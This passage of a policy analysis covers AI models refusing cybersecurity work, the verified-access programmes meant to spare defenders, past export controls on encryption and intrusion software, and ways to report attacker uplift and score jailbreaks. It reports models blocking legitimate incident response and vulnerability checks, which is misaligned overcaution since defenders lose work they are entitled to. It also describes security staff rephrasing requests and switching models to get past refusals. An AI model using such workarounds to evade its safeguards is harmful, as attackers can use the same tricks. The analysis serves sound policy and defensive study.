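Campbell and colleagues say the refusals occur because defenders' requests resemble attackers'. Prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for other prompts. This explanation fits malware analysis well but system hardening less well, because hardening mostly means tightening settings and turning off unneeded services, which doesn't sound much like an attack.

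The models refused 21.8% of prompts in which users said they were authorised, for example by writing "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), and 11.6% of prompts without such a statement. Users who mentioned authorisation may have been asking for riskier things, so the researchers also reworded refused prompts to remove the statement, and the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of that fall could be luck, because a model sometimes answers an unchanged prompt on the second try. The overall refusal rate implies that only about 6% of the prompts, or roughly 140, mentioned authorisation.

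The study is a weak guide to current refusal rates. All three models date from 2024, before Anthropic introduced its real-time classifiers, so the study mostly tested refusals that developers had trained into the models. It detected refusals by searching the answers for typical phrases. It counted vague answers and suggestions to consult a professional along with outright refusals, so the 12.2% includes some answers that gave partial help.

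The finding about authorisation probably points to a lasting problem, though, because attackers can also write "I'm on the blue team", and a model that accepted every such claim would be easy to fool. Campbell and colleagues suspect that models have learned to treat these claims as a jailbreak attempt. To treat defenders differently, a company has to check who they are before the conversation starts.

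### Refusals during a break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test, leaving Hugging Face with more than 17,000 recorded events to examine in July 2026. Its staff wanted an AI model to reconstruct what had happened, list the stolen passwords and keys, and separate real damage from decoys, which meant giving the model the attacker's actual commands and exploit code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the commercial models it tried first blocked these requests. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) names them as Claude Opus and Fable. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model they could run on their own computers, and finished in hours what they said would usually take days.

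Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty*, a commentary on the case from Cisco's security research group, argues that defenders lose time with every refusal, while attackers just choose a model that doesn't refuse. It claims that switching models delayed Hugging Face's response, but Hugging Face did not report a delay, and the speed of its investigation suggests that any delay was short. Talos' more convincing point is that hosting open models is Hugging Face's business. A hospital whose model refused in the middle of an attack would probably have no other model ready.

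Hugging Face also recommended that defenders prepare an open model in advance, but said the incident was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, thought the refusals deserved more attention than the break-in.

Security companies have begun to design their products to handle refusals by AI models. TechTarget describes an alliance of 15 such companies, founded in July, that has proposed a design for switching to another model when the first one refuses. In a lab exercise, the threat-detection firm ExtraHop found that many models refused to investigate an attack on a known Windows flaw when its staff named the flaw. Most of these models agreed when the staff instead described the attack as a server making connections it shouldn't, but one major model refused every version. Attackers can rephrase their requests too, so this workaround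 does not show that the safeguards distinguish attackers from defenders.

Using several models can help defenders find more vulnerabilities as well as work around refusals. TechTarget also cites tests by Palo Alto Networks in which no single model found more than 40% of the vulnerabilities, and different models found largely different ones. But some people use less capable models to avoid being blocked. A practitioner at Suzu Labs told SC Media that he still used Opus 4.6 for security work because newer models increasingly blocked legitimate analysis.

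### Fewer blocks in November

Anthropic's new safeguards for Fable 5.2 produced about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks in early tests than Fable 5.1's did, and the company considers them just as robust, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

In the invented example, a 60% fall would take the total from 50,940 blocks to about 20,400. If the classifier still caught all 990 malicious requests, the share of legitimate requests it wrongly blocked would fall from 5% to 1.9%. So Anthropic could have removed most of the blocks without letting more attackers through. The fall in blocks is good evidence that the classifier hinders defenders less. But it is almost no evidence about robustness, because letting all 990 malicious requests through would have lowered the original total by only 2%. Anthropic has to test robustness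 separately.

Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit writing, and sends those requests to the older Opus 4.8. Many users therefore get a weaker answer instead of none, so the blocks do less harm than Moussouris's phrase "friendly fire" suggests. They still do harm if the older model can't do the job or also blocks the request.

### Who gets a model with fewer safeguards?

AI companies try to spare defenders through verified-access programmes, which give vetted users a model with fewer cyber safeguards.

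*Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that Project Glasswing started in April with about 50 members. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing organisations of that importance is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but it leaves out nearly every hospital.

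Those outside Glasswing can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic expanded in October 2026. The announcement, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), acknowledged that the safeguards on its general models "block most cyber work". Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | User limit | Target review time |
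|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Testing critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

The hospital engineer's test would probably fall under Defense Access, which includes checking whether a vulnerability is real. Her employer would have to confirm its identity, describe its security work and attest that it uses multi-factor authentication. From 15 December 2026 it must also use phishing-resistant login and stop using long-lived access keys. These are good precautions because anyone who stole the account would also get the model, but they exclude some of the badly defended organisations that most need help. A two-day wait is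 short for a planned application but may be too long for an organisation that applies only after an attack has started.

The rules are harder on small testing firms. A firm without one of the recognised accreditations or listings can get Red Team Access only if it has been registered for at least a year, employs at least two testers with offensive security certificates and can document recent client work. People who look for flaws on their own can't get it at all. Firms also need separate approval before they use the model on client work.

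Anthropic may reject some applicants for reasons they can't change. It considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access, and it is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. It reviews every top-tier application with the US government. Moussouris predicted in July that most defenders would never qualify for Mythos. The October expansion made her prediction less accurate, because even Defense Access now includes Mythos models and individuals can apply for it.

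OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026. By April OpenAI was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Approved users meet fewer refusals when they analyse malware or test patches, but the safeguards still block requests to steal passwords or attack other people's systems. In OpenAI's React example, the version for vetted defenders would not run the exploit against a live website, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI first offered to defenders of critical infrastructure, would.

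These programmes give Anthropic and OpenAI a lot of influence over who can defend themselves well. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Vetting can also fail, as it did when Peter Williams sold exploits to a Russian broker while running a company that supplied only approved governments.

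In August Anthropic began letting business customers have Mythos, a restricted model, scan their code without giving them direct access to it. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot give the model their own instructions (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). An attacker would find this much harder to misuse than direct access. The service suits companies that write software, but it would not have helped the hospital engineer, who doesn't own the file server's code and needed an exploit rather than a patch.

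### The case for restriction

Criminals and governments misuse commercial models. Anthropic has linked hundreds of accounts to misuse, and OSS Malta's *AI-Fueled Cyberattack* describes state-sponsored hackers who used Claude in an attack. Anthropic then used Claude to help identify the attackers and sort through the stolen data. Hugging Face could not get a commercial model to do similar work.

The argument for restriction is strongest when a new model is far better than anything else an attacker can get. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November 2026 to a small number of approved customers because of concerns that it could greatly strengthen attacks if misused (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits for 948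 Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same supporting software. An attacker limited to GPT-5.6 Sol would lack hundreds of those exploits.

Keeping such a model from the public also gives defenders time to patch, which was the purpose of Glasswing. But Anthropic (2026) admitted in October that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough, although the partners had found many vulnerabilities.

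Supporters of restriction can also cite the security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), dated 22 June, warned that AI was making attacks easier and shortening the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation. The agencies expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence within months. But they did not ask for limits on models. They told organisations to patch faster, disconnect systems that needn't be online and use AI in their own defence, because attackers were already using it. Defenders can't easily use AI this way if their model refuses security work.

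### The case for wide release

Security researcher Joshua Saxe believes that restricting AI models leaves everyone less safe. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, points out that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their own software before releasing it. He argues that skilled attackers have less to gain from AI than defenders do because they can already break into almost any organisation. Attackers can also use open models, which he estimates are only a few months behind closed ones, and strip out the safeguards. He expects them to avoid closed models, where company staff can watch them and shut them out. He would therefore release strong closed models widely and rely on monitoring, abuse detection and rapid response. He also wants American companies to release stronger open models, mainly because he thinks depending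 on Chinese ones is more dangerous than the help attackers would get.

Some of this has held up well. Attackers use open models, and monitoring has an advantage over blocking because an attacker who stays on a commercial service leaves a record there. But Saxe was probably wrong that attackers would largely avoid closed models. The attackers whom Britain's NCSC described in November used both open models and illegally resold access to closed ones, which they would be unlikely to pay for if the free models were just as good. Saxe also wrote on 1 July that AI had so far mostly improved existing tactics without causing a crisis. The rise in attacks that the NCSC reported came later, although those attackers also relied on familiar weaknesses.

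His claim that defenders have more to gain assumes that they can act on what they find. Software makers often can, but a faster supply of exploits would hurt the hospital that needs 30 days to install a patch. Monitoring can also come too late, because an attacker keeps any exploit the model has already written, even if the company closes the account within an hour.

Saxe and his opponents could both be right about different tasks. Blocking prevents the most harm where closed models are far ahead of open ones, as GPT-6 Cyber probably is at writing new exploits. It prevents very little where an open model can already do the task. In July, for example, an open model was good enough to analyse 17,000 records of a break-in.

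## Was the offensive framing to blame?

The offensive framing was only partly to blame. Describing a capability as a weapon probably contributed to the June 2026 directive and to the harshest parts of the American intrusion-software proposal of 2015. It explains much less about the encryption rules, and some rules whose backers talked about little except attacks had almost no effect on defenders.

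| | Encryption | Intrusion software | German ban on tools | Listing of NSO | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How officials or campaigners described the danger | Foreign targets, and later criminals, whom nobody could overhear | Governments spying on dissidents | Programs for breaking into computers | Spyware aimed at journalists and activists | A bypass that unlocked a cyberweapon |
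| Evidence | Mostly secret | Known sales to Libya and elsewhere | A treaty commitment, no measurement | Findings about past customers | Amazon's tests; unpublished government tests |
| What the rule covered | Most products with keys over 40 bits | Products and know-how for making or running intrusion software | Programs "whose purpose" is illegal access | American exports to named companies | Use of two models by any foreign national |
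| Who complied | American software makers | Companies and researchers in member states | German researchers and toolmakers | American suppliers | Anthropic, which cut off everyone |
| Was the target hindered? | Smaller states and firms, yes; major powers, no | Unclear | Little sign of it | Yes, but it stayed in business | No evidence of it |
| Documented cost to defenders | Weak keys at home; exposed servers until at least 2016 | One hacking contest missed a year | Researchers withdrew tools | Almost none | 18 days without Fable 5; longer for some foreign partners |
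| Time to repair | Eight years from the 40-bit limit to its repeal | Four years | Two years | None needed | 18 days |

An alarming description does not have to lead to a rule that restricts defenders. The Commerce Department described NSO in alarming terms, but its rule left most defenders unaffected because it named companies instead of a kind of software. President Biden's spyware order also left them unaffected because it did not restrict research.

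### Two controls from one meeting

The two controls added at the Wassenaar meeting of December 2013 come close to an experiment on this question. One covered intrusion software and the other covered network surveillance equipment. Both responded to the same fears for dissidents, but the intrusion software control caused most of the later dispute. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) compares the wording of the two.

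The surveillance control applies only to equipment that works on a national-grade network, analyses the traffic of individual applications, and extracts and indexes selected content. The equipment must also search by personal details such as a name or email address, and map a person's or group's relationships. A hospital's intrusion-detection system inspects traffic too, but the control doesn't cover it because the hospital's network is much smaller. The definition of intrusion software covered more defenders because it had only two conditions, and a program could meet each of them in more than one way.

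The comparison is imperfect, because few defenders run equipment on that scale and the drafters had an easier job. But the same fear led to both a narrow rule and a broad one, so fear alone cannot explain why the second was so broad.

Ruohonen and Kimppa also point out that the broad definition missed many attacks. For example, an attacker can sometimes steal data by typing database commands into a form on a website, and it is unclear whether those commands are "externally provided instructions" under the definition. Drafters who understood attacks and thought only about them would probably have written a different definition.

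### What the encryption rules were for

The state's interest in reading messages explains the encryption rules better than any description of the danger does. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) traces the controls to the years after the Second World War, when nearly all encryption was military. Officials began talking about terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles in the 1990s, when they had to defend the controls in public. They could not comfortably say that most American interception targeted other countries, many of them friendly.

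That description came decades after the rules, so it cannot have caused them, and it may even have weakened them. Once officials justified the controls by citing police needs, their proposals moved towards access under a court order and away from the broad interception that intelligence agencies wanted. Those agencies then supported the proposals less vocally.

The state's interest also explains two policies that would otherwise look odd. In 1993 the government proposed an 80-bit cipher, much stronger than DES, with a built-in way for officials to read the messages. In 2000 it freed retail products but kept tighter controls on products that protect large communications networks, which Diffie and Landau describe as the main target of American interception. A government worried mainly about criminals would have had more reason to restrict the retail products.

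China's vulnerability rules also fit this explanation, since they give the state early knowledge of unpatched flaws. Ruohonen and Kimppa suspect that the obscure term "intrusion software" let Western governments avoid discussing their own hacking, though they call this speculative. The 2015 proposal did exempt exports for the US government. But the United States then tried to remove the whole control, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to protect its own supply of exploits.

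### Drafting, national additions and missing experts

Loose drafting is the best explanation for the German ban. The treaty behind section 202c described the same danger but exempted authorised testing, and the German legislature left that exemption out. Both texts were about attack tools, so the offensive framing cannot explain why only the German one lacked the exemption.

Much of the trouble in 2015 came from what the United States added to the Wassenaar text. Wassenaar has no body that can review or veto its members' rules, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security used that freedom to cover penetration-testing products and proprietary research on vulnerabilities. These additions help to explain why Americans protested more than Europeans did. The problem with malware sandboxes and the cancelled appearance at the Tokyo contest came from the agreed text. The offensive framing may also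 have influenced the American additions, since a plan to refuse nearly every licence for zero-day capabilities makes sense if you picture zero-day exploits only in attackers' hands.

Ruohonen and Kimppa see a parallel between the two disputes, because in both, governments involved too few people who understood the technology. This explanation fits Wassenaar well, since the text gained exemptions for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to incidents after two outside experts joined the American delegation. But the NSA advised on the encryption controls and understood cryptography as well as anyone, so a lack of expertise is a poor explanation for that dispute. The government also had the National Research Council's advice for more than three years before it removed most of the limits.

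Experts would not necessarily have agreed either. Ruohonen and Kimppa note that almost all human rights activists opposed the encryption controls but that they split over the control on intrusion software. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) sided with the security industry, while other groups had campaigned for the control.

The burden of the German and encryption rules fell on defenders partly because only law-abiding people comply. That would have been true even if officials had described the technology in neutral terms, and it doesn't explain why they made a rule broad. It also matters less when the target of a rule depends on law-abiding people. For example, NSO needed lenders, and Hacking Team needed an Italian licence.

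The offensive framing explains the June 2026 shutdown better than it explains the other cases. Loose drafting cannot explain the shutdown, since Lutnick reportedly wanted everyone to lose access. Officials also dismissed comparisons with other models because of the reputation Mythos already had. But their distrust of the company probably mattered at least as much as the framing.

### The price of breaking a key

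A description of an attack can also help defenders. In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (January 1996), Blaze, Diffie and colleagues calculated how quickly attackers with different budgets could find a key by trying every possibility. The Business Software Alliance, one of the industry groups that complained about lost sales, supported the seven cryptographers and computer scientists, but they showed their calculations, so readers could check them.

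One of their examples was a chip that its owner can reprogram to do a single task very fast. Mounted on a card, it cost about $400 and tested 30 million keys a second. Finding a 40-bit key takes about 550 billion (2^39) attempts on average, so the card would need five hours. A 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long, or 38 years. Twenty-five such chips would cut the times to 12 minutes and 18 months. An attacker with more money could order custom chips, which were faster for the price.

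| Attacker | Budget | Average time, 40-bit key | Average time, 56-bit key | Key length needed in late 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker using spare computer time | Tiny | 1 week | Infeasible | 45 bits |
| Hacker with one card | $400 | 5 hours | 38 years | 50 bits |
| Small business | $10,000 | 12 minutes | 556 days | 55 bits |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | 0.18 to 24 seconds | 3 hours to 19 days | 60 bits |
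| Big company | $10 million | 0.005 to 0.7 seconds | 6 minutes to 13 hours | 70 bits |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds | 75 bits |

Where the table gives a range, the shorter time is for custom chips. The 40-bit column may be too pessimistic because the card's speed was for DES, while exportable products often used RC4, which takes longer to set up for each key. Blaze and colleagues thought such differences were equivalent to at most about eight extra bits of key length. Eight bits multiply the work by 256, so the hacker would need nearly two months instead of five hours, but a corporate department would still need less than two hours.

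They started from the 75 bits needed against an intelligence agency and worked out how many would still be safe in 20 years. Computing power that doubles every 18 months cancels about 13 bits in that time, so they allowed 14 and recommended at least 90.

They also noted that encrypting with a 128-bit key usually took little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit one, so they saw no economic reason to give less sensitive messages weaker protection.

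### The machine that broke DES

The study did not persuade the government, which later that year offered 56-bit exports as a concession to companies that promised key recovery. Officials also told Congress that DES was very hard to break. In June 1997 William Crowell, deputy director of the NSA, told a House committee that breaking one DES message had taken 78,000 computers 96 days, and that the same effort would take 7,000 years against a 64-bit key (quoted in EFF's *Cracking DES*, 1998). Eight more bits would turn 96 days into about 67 years, so his figure was roughly a hundred times too high.

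He made a more serious mistake in his choice of attacker. The 78,000 machines were ordinary computers, but anyone who seriously wanted to break DES would buy chips made for the purpose. After the hearing, the committee replaced a bill to end the export controls with one intended to do the opposite. In this case officials put defenders at risk by playing down an attack.

Michael Wiener, one of the seven people behind the 1996 study, had published a detailed design for a DES-breaking machine in 1993, but people went on using DES. EFF then built such a machine by connecting an ordinary personal computer to a large array of custom chips. Each chip tried keys and threw out those that produced obvious nonsense, and the computer checked the few that remained. In July 1998 the machine won a public contest by finding a DES key in 56 hours. The decrypted message read "It's time for those 128-, 192-,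 and 256-bit keys". EFF put the machine's cost at less than $250,000.

The machine, which tested 88 billion keys a second, was a little lucky to find the right one after trying only about a quarter of the possibilities. *Data Encryption Standard*, from the US standards agency NIST, gives an average search time of about 4.5 days. That is between the 3 hours and 19 days that Blaze and colleagues had estimated for a slightly larger budget, so their forecast held up reasonably well. In January 1999, EFF and a network of nearly 100,000 volunteers' computers found another DES key in just over 22 hours.

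EFF published the full design so that others could check it, but only on paper, because posting it online might have broken the export rules. Those rules therefore obstructed research into how weak the permitted encryption was.

On 16 September 1998, two months after the contest, the government relaxed its policy. According to the White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Policy* (1998), companies could export 56-bit products after one technical review, without a plan for key recovery. They could also send encryption of any strength to subsidiaries of American firms in most of the world, and to insurers, health organisations and online merchants in 45 countries.

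The timing suggests that the machine helped, but the other evidence is weak. In the White House's *Press Briefing by the Vice President* (1998), officials credited talks with industry that had intensified in March, before the contest. None mentioned the machine in their opening remarks. Diffie and Landau attribute the repeal in 2000 to the growth of the internet, open-source software, and pressure from Congress and Europe, among other causes. They call the 1998 change "too little, too late", because by then customers wanted 128-bit keys.

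The machine may have made the concession easier. If a small charity could break DES, the intelligence agencies had less to lose from letting companies export it than they had implied. The machine also made permission to sell DES a poor reward for accepting key recovery. Its effect on technical advice is clearer. NIST cited the machine in explaining why 56-bit ciphers had become vulnerable, and the revised standard recommended Triple DES, which applies DES three times.

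### Why these measurements helped

The study was about attack, and the machine was a tool for attackers. Both helped defenders because the victims were ordinary users of encryption, who could do something about the problem.

The study described attackers by budget, so a bank could decide which of them it feared and read off the key length it needed. A later study, *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, objected that organisations find it very hard to identify their attackers and even harder to judge their power. It instead assumed that DES had been good enough for commercial use until 1982, and extrapolated from there. The objection is fair to any method that requires defenders to identify their attackers precisely. But a bank that couldn't choose an attacker from the 1996 table could prepare for the one with the largest budget, because longer keys cost so little.

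The remedy was also available. Schneier recounts in *The Legacy of DES* that academics had proposed Triple DES in 1985 and that NIST had been looking for a replacement for DES since 1997. NIST chose one with keys of at least 128 bits.

The campaigners behind the Wassenaar controls also had a particular attacker in mind, a government that bought spyware. They had no estimate of what such a government would lose without European suppliers, and dissidents had to rely on licensing officials to protect them. In June 2026, Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much the bypass would help an attacker, and the government's remedy took the models away from defenders.

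However, the cost of breaking a key by trying every possibility is unusually easy to calculate before building a machine, because every attempt takes about the same work. Nobody can calculate this way how long an attacker will need to find an unknown flaw in a file server. A longer key also hinders attackers while barely burdening defenders, whereas restricting an exploit takes it away from both.

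### Whose complaints survive

Much of this evidence comes from people who opposed the controls or worked under them. Whitfield Diffie helped write both the 1996 study and the history of the encryption rules, he and Landau worked for the computer maker Sun Microsystems, and EFF built its machine to win an argument. People burdened by a rule have little reason to record its benefits, and those benefits are hard to record because they are sales and attacks that never happened. Historians and lawyers also tend to write about rules that caused disputes, so controls that worked without dispute are less likely to appear in this comparison.

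Some opponents of the controls acknowledged their success. Diffie and Landau wrote that the United States had tried for fifty years to prevent the widespread use of encryption and that the policy "succeeded for forty of those years". The National Research Council, which wanted the controls loosened, found that they had a "nontrivial impact" abroad. These judgments deserve more weight than the same claims from officials who defended the controls.

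Missing evidence can also hide failures. Ruohonen and Kimppa found it extremely difficult to connect particular exports with government hacking in countries such as Saudi Arabia, Libya and Syria. Without that connection, nobody can say how much spyware reached those governments despite the controls.

Selection bias weakens some conclusions more than others. However unusual the NSO listing is, it shows that officials can describe a danger as an attack and still spare most defenders. The German ban shows that a vaguely worded law can drive lawful tools off the internet without any known prosecutions. But these cases cannot show how often controls on security tools do more harm than good. To find out, researchers would have to examine every such control from a given period, including the forgotten ones, and trace who applied for licences, whom officials refused and what those applicants did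 next. Licensing agencies hold some of those records, but they have none for security researchers who never applied.

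## How should an evaluation report state attacker uplift?

The 1996 study of key lengths was useful to defenders because it stated who the attacker was, what the attack would cost and what would stop it. Developers can describe the abilities of AI models in the same way, although their figures will be rougher. Suppose a company tests a new model on 100 known flaws in server software. For each flaw, the model gets a description and the unpatched code, and it writes a working exploit for 40 of them. The company could publish one sentence:

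> The model exploited 40 of 100 known flaws in widely used server software without human help.

An official who reads this learns that the model can attack servers. The natural response is to keep it away from attackers, perhaps by blocking its release or requiring a licence. But the company could also report the same test like this:

> The new model wrote working exploits for 40 of 100 known flaws in server software. The best free model, which anyone can download, wrote them for 34, so an attacker who cannot write exploits would gain about 6 percentage points by switching to the new model (95% interval: −7 to +19). Each model had four hours and $50 of computing per flaw, and nobody was defending the servers. The developer had switched off the new model's safeguards for this test. With them on, it exploited 3 flaws. A free model will probably reach 40 within four months. The new model also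 repaired 58 of the flaws, and the free one repaired 41. All 100 flaws already have patches, and installing them stops all of these exploits.

This version gives the official little reason to restrict the model, because attackers would still have a free model that is nearly as good, while defenders would lose the better repair tool. The obvious policy is to get the patches installed, for example by paying for extra staff at hospitals. The official might also notice that the public version, with its safeguards on, is much less useful to an attacker than the free model. The remaining danger is that someone steals the model or gets past its safeguards, so it would make sense to ask how well the company has protected the model and its safeguards.

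A fuller report can also support a restriction. Suppose the free model had exploited only 4 flaws, its developers were a year behind, and 30 of the 100 flaws had no patch. An attacker would gain 36 points, with an interval of about 26 to 46. The company would have a good case for giving the model only to the software's makers until they had fixed those 30 flaws. The one-sentence version would not change, so an official who had only that sentence could not tell which policy was right.

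Claims of attacker uplift often lack a comparison. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, posed as would-be attackers and got four leading chatbots to produce workable plans for an attack on the power grid, each in under 12 hours. Kornbluh's summary does not compare these plans with what the investigators could have written in 12 hours with a search engine.

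### Choosing the attacker and the alternative

Developers' safety policies mostly cover unskilled attackers. The Frontier Model Forum found that they generally leave out how highly skilled, well-resourced groups might use a model, although those groups may be able to do the most harm. A state's hacking team that could already exploit 90 of the 100 flaws would gain nothing by the measure above, but the model might let it finish in a day instead of a month. A report should therefore give separate figures for different attackers, and for the most skilled ones it should probably measure time saved. The Forum also considers it an open question whether one attacker's large gain is more worrying than small gains that add up across thousands of novices.

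Some companies already include a few of these details in their thresholds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collected the cyber thresholds that AI developers had published. One of the most specific came from Magic, which makes AI for programmers. It included a malicious person with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate who, after three months and $1 million of computing, has "a substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. This specifies an attacker, a time and a budget, although "substantial" is vague. Meta specified a baseline by comparing the cost of an attack with the price of similar services on the black market. OpenAI's highest level, "Critical", specified neither a human attacker nor a baseline. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical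 systems without human help.

In November OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber that rating. It had written nearly six times as many Linux exploits as GPT-5.6 Sol. Bot Mutiny reports that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on another test, ExploitGym, only one and a half times the 32.1% of GPT-5.6 Cyber, the previous model specialised in security. The different tests may explain part of the gap between these ratios, but the comparison models also differ. The improvement over GPT-5.6 Cyber matters to an approved defender who already had that model, but an attacker who could not get it would have started from something weaker. Reports should therefore choose the attacker's alternative and the defender's alternative separately.

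A report should also choose the denominator of a success rate carefully. GPT-6 Cyber wrote exploits for 55% of the 1,724 Linux flaws it reproduced, but that figure would overstate its success rate if it had tried and failed to reproduce others.

### Scoring a jailbreak

The severity scale for jailbreaks that Anthropic proposed on 30 June 2026, after the dispute over Fable 5, has four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
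- **Breadth** is the number of distinct attack tasks for which the same technique works.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little human effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily someone else could obtain the technique.

Capability gain means the same thing as attacker uplift, so the scale includes the comparison that was missing from the argument in June. Anthropic described what would earn a low or a high score but gave no numbers and no rule for combining the four criteria, and that rule could matter a lot. Suppose each criterion gets 0 to 3 points, and there are two techniques to score. The first is a sentence posted online that makes a model write proofs of concept for flaws that already have patches. It works on the first try, but several free models will do the same without any trick. The second is known to one laboratory, takes weeks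 of skilled prompting, and unlocks complete attacks that no other public model can carry out.

| | Posted sentence | Laboratory technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 3 |
| Breadth | 2 | 3 |
| Ease of weaponisation | 3 | 1 |
| Discoverability | 3 | 1 |
| Sum | 8 | 8 |
| Product | 0 | 9 |

Adding the points makes the two look equally serious, even though the posted sentence gives attackers nothing new. Multiplying the points avoids this, because a jailbreak with no capability gain then scores zero however easy it is to use. But mistakenly scoring one factor as zero would hide a real danger.

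The scores also change with time, so each one needs a date. Capability gain falls when a competitor releases a better model, and discoverability rises sharply when someone posts the technique. Scores also depend on how widely the testers looked, because they can judge a technique's breadth only by trying it on many tasks. Officials had a similar worry about the Amazon bypass.

The scale does not account for defensive value. If the company responded to the posted sentence by blocking all proofs of concept, the hospital engineer would lose the program that found her three unpatched servers, while thieves would move to a free model. The jailbreak would get the same score whether defenders lost no time to the fix or thousands of hours. It would be better to report the fix's burden on defenders separately than to subtract defensive value from the score, which could make a very dangerous jailbreak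 look mild because it was also useful. When Anthropic introduced its stricter classifier for Fable 5, it said how often the classifier blocked the Amazon technique but gave no figure for the extra harmless requests it would flag.

Anthropic called the June version a work in progress and expected it to change as partners commented. The top of the scale needs work because Anthropic's example of the most severe jailbreaks was one that attackers were already using to devastating effect on power grids or banks. Anthropic promised to start countermeasures immediately for jailbreaks at this level, but officials would want to act before attackers got that far.

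### From a test score to a probability

A severity score doesn't measure expected harm. Jackson and colleagues propose estimating it with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each uncertain event to the ones it makes more or less likely. Analysts give each event a probability that depends on the events pointing to it, and revise the probabilities when new evidence arrives.

For example, suppose a regulator wants to act if a model is likely to cause more than 10 extra break-ins a year among 1,000 hospitals. The analysts think there is a 50% chance that the model's success in the laboratory carries over to real hospital networks. If it does, they expect criminals to adopt the model with a probability of 60% and to cause 30 extra break-ins. If it doesn't, the probability of adoption is 10%, and the criminals cause 5. The expected number is:

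0.5 × 0.6 × 30 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 5 = 9.25

This is just under the limit. The analysts then test the model on a network with people defending it, and it succeeds. They believe a model whose ability carries over would pass this test 80% of the time, and one whose ability does not would pass 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the ability carries over rises from 50% to 80%:

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

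| Assumptions | Expected extra break-ins |
|---|---|
| Before the new test | 9.25 |
| After the new test | 14.5 |
| After the new test, if faster patching cuts the 30 break-ins to 10 | 4.9 |
| After the new test, if the chance of adoption is 30% instead of 60% | 7.3 |

The new test takes the model over the limit. Faster patching would bring it back under without any restriction on the model, so evaluators can use a network like this to compare remedies as well as measure danger. The last row is a reason for caution, because halving a number that nobody has measured also brings the model under the limit. A company and a regulator could each choose the estimate that suited them, though they would have to write it down, and others could then dispute it.

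Jackson and colleagues demonstrated the method on phishing and did not propose a definitive threshold. They argue that thresholds should be quantitative even when the evidence is uncertain, so that people can tell when a model is getting close to one. The Frontier Model Forum agrees that risk-based thresholds measure the right thing directly, but considers them hard to apply reliably because nobody can estimate future risks well. This is one reason most companies use capability-based thresholds.

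### Who has to prove the danger?

When the evidence is ambiguous, the outcome depends on whether the government has to prove that a model is dangerous or the company has to prove that it is safe. In October 2026, a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress became public. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

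A rule like this would probably have prevented the June shutdown, or at least forced officials to show a judge their tests. But it sets a very high bar for an evaluation report. Even the worrying version of the invented finding, with its 36-point gain and 30 unpatched flaws, would show only that attackers could do more, not that a catastrophe was about to happen. To prove that, the government would need evidence that someone was preparing an attack, which evaluators don't have and intelligence agencies may not get in time.

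Other American proposals put the burden on the company. Kornbluh describes a bill from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs that would have government-assigned testers check models before release, and she compares this with the approval of new drugs. The comparison is helpful if lawmakers also weigh benefits against harms, as drug regulators weigh a medicine's benefits against its side effects. A company that had to prove its model gave attackers no help at all could never release one that writes exploits, however useful it was for testing patches.

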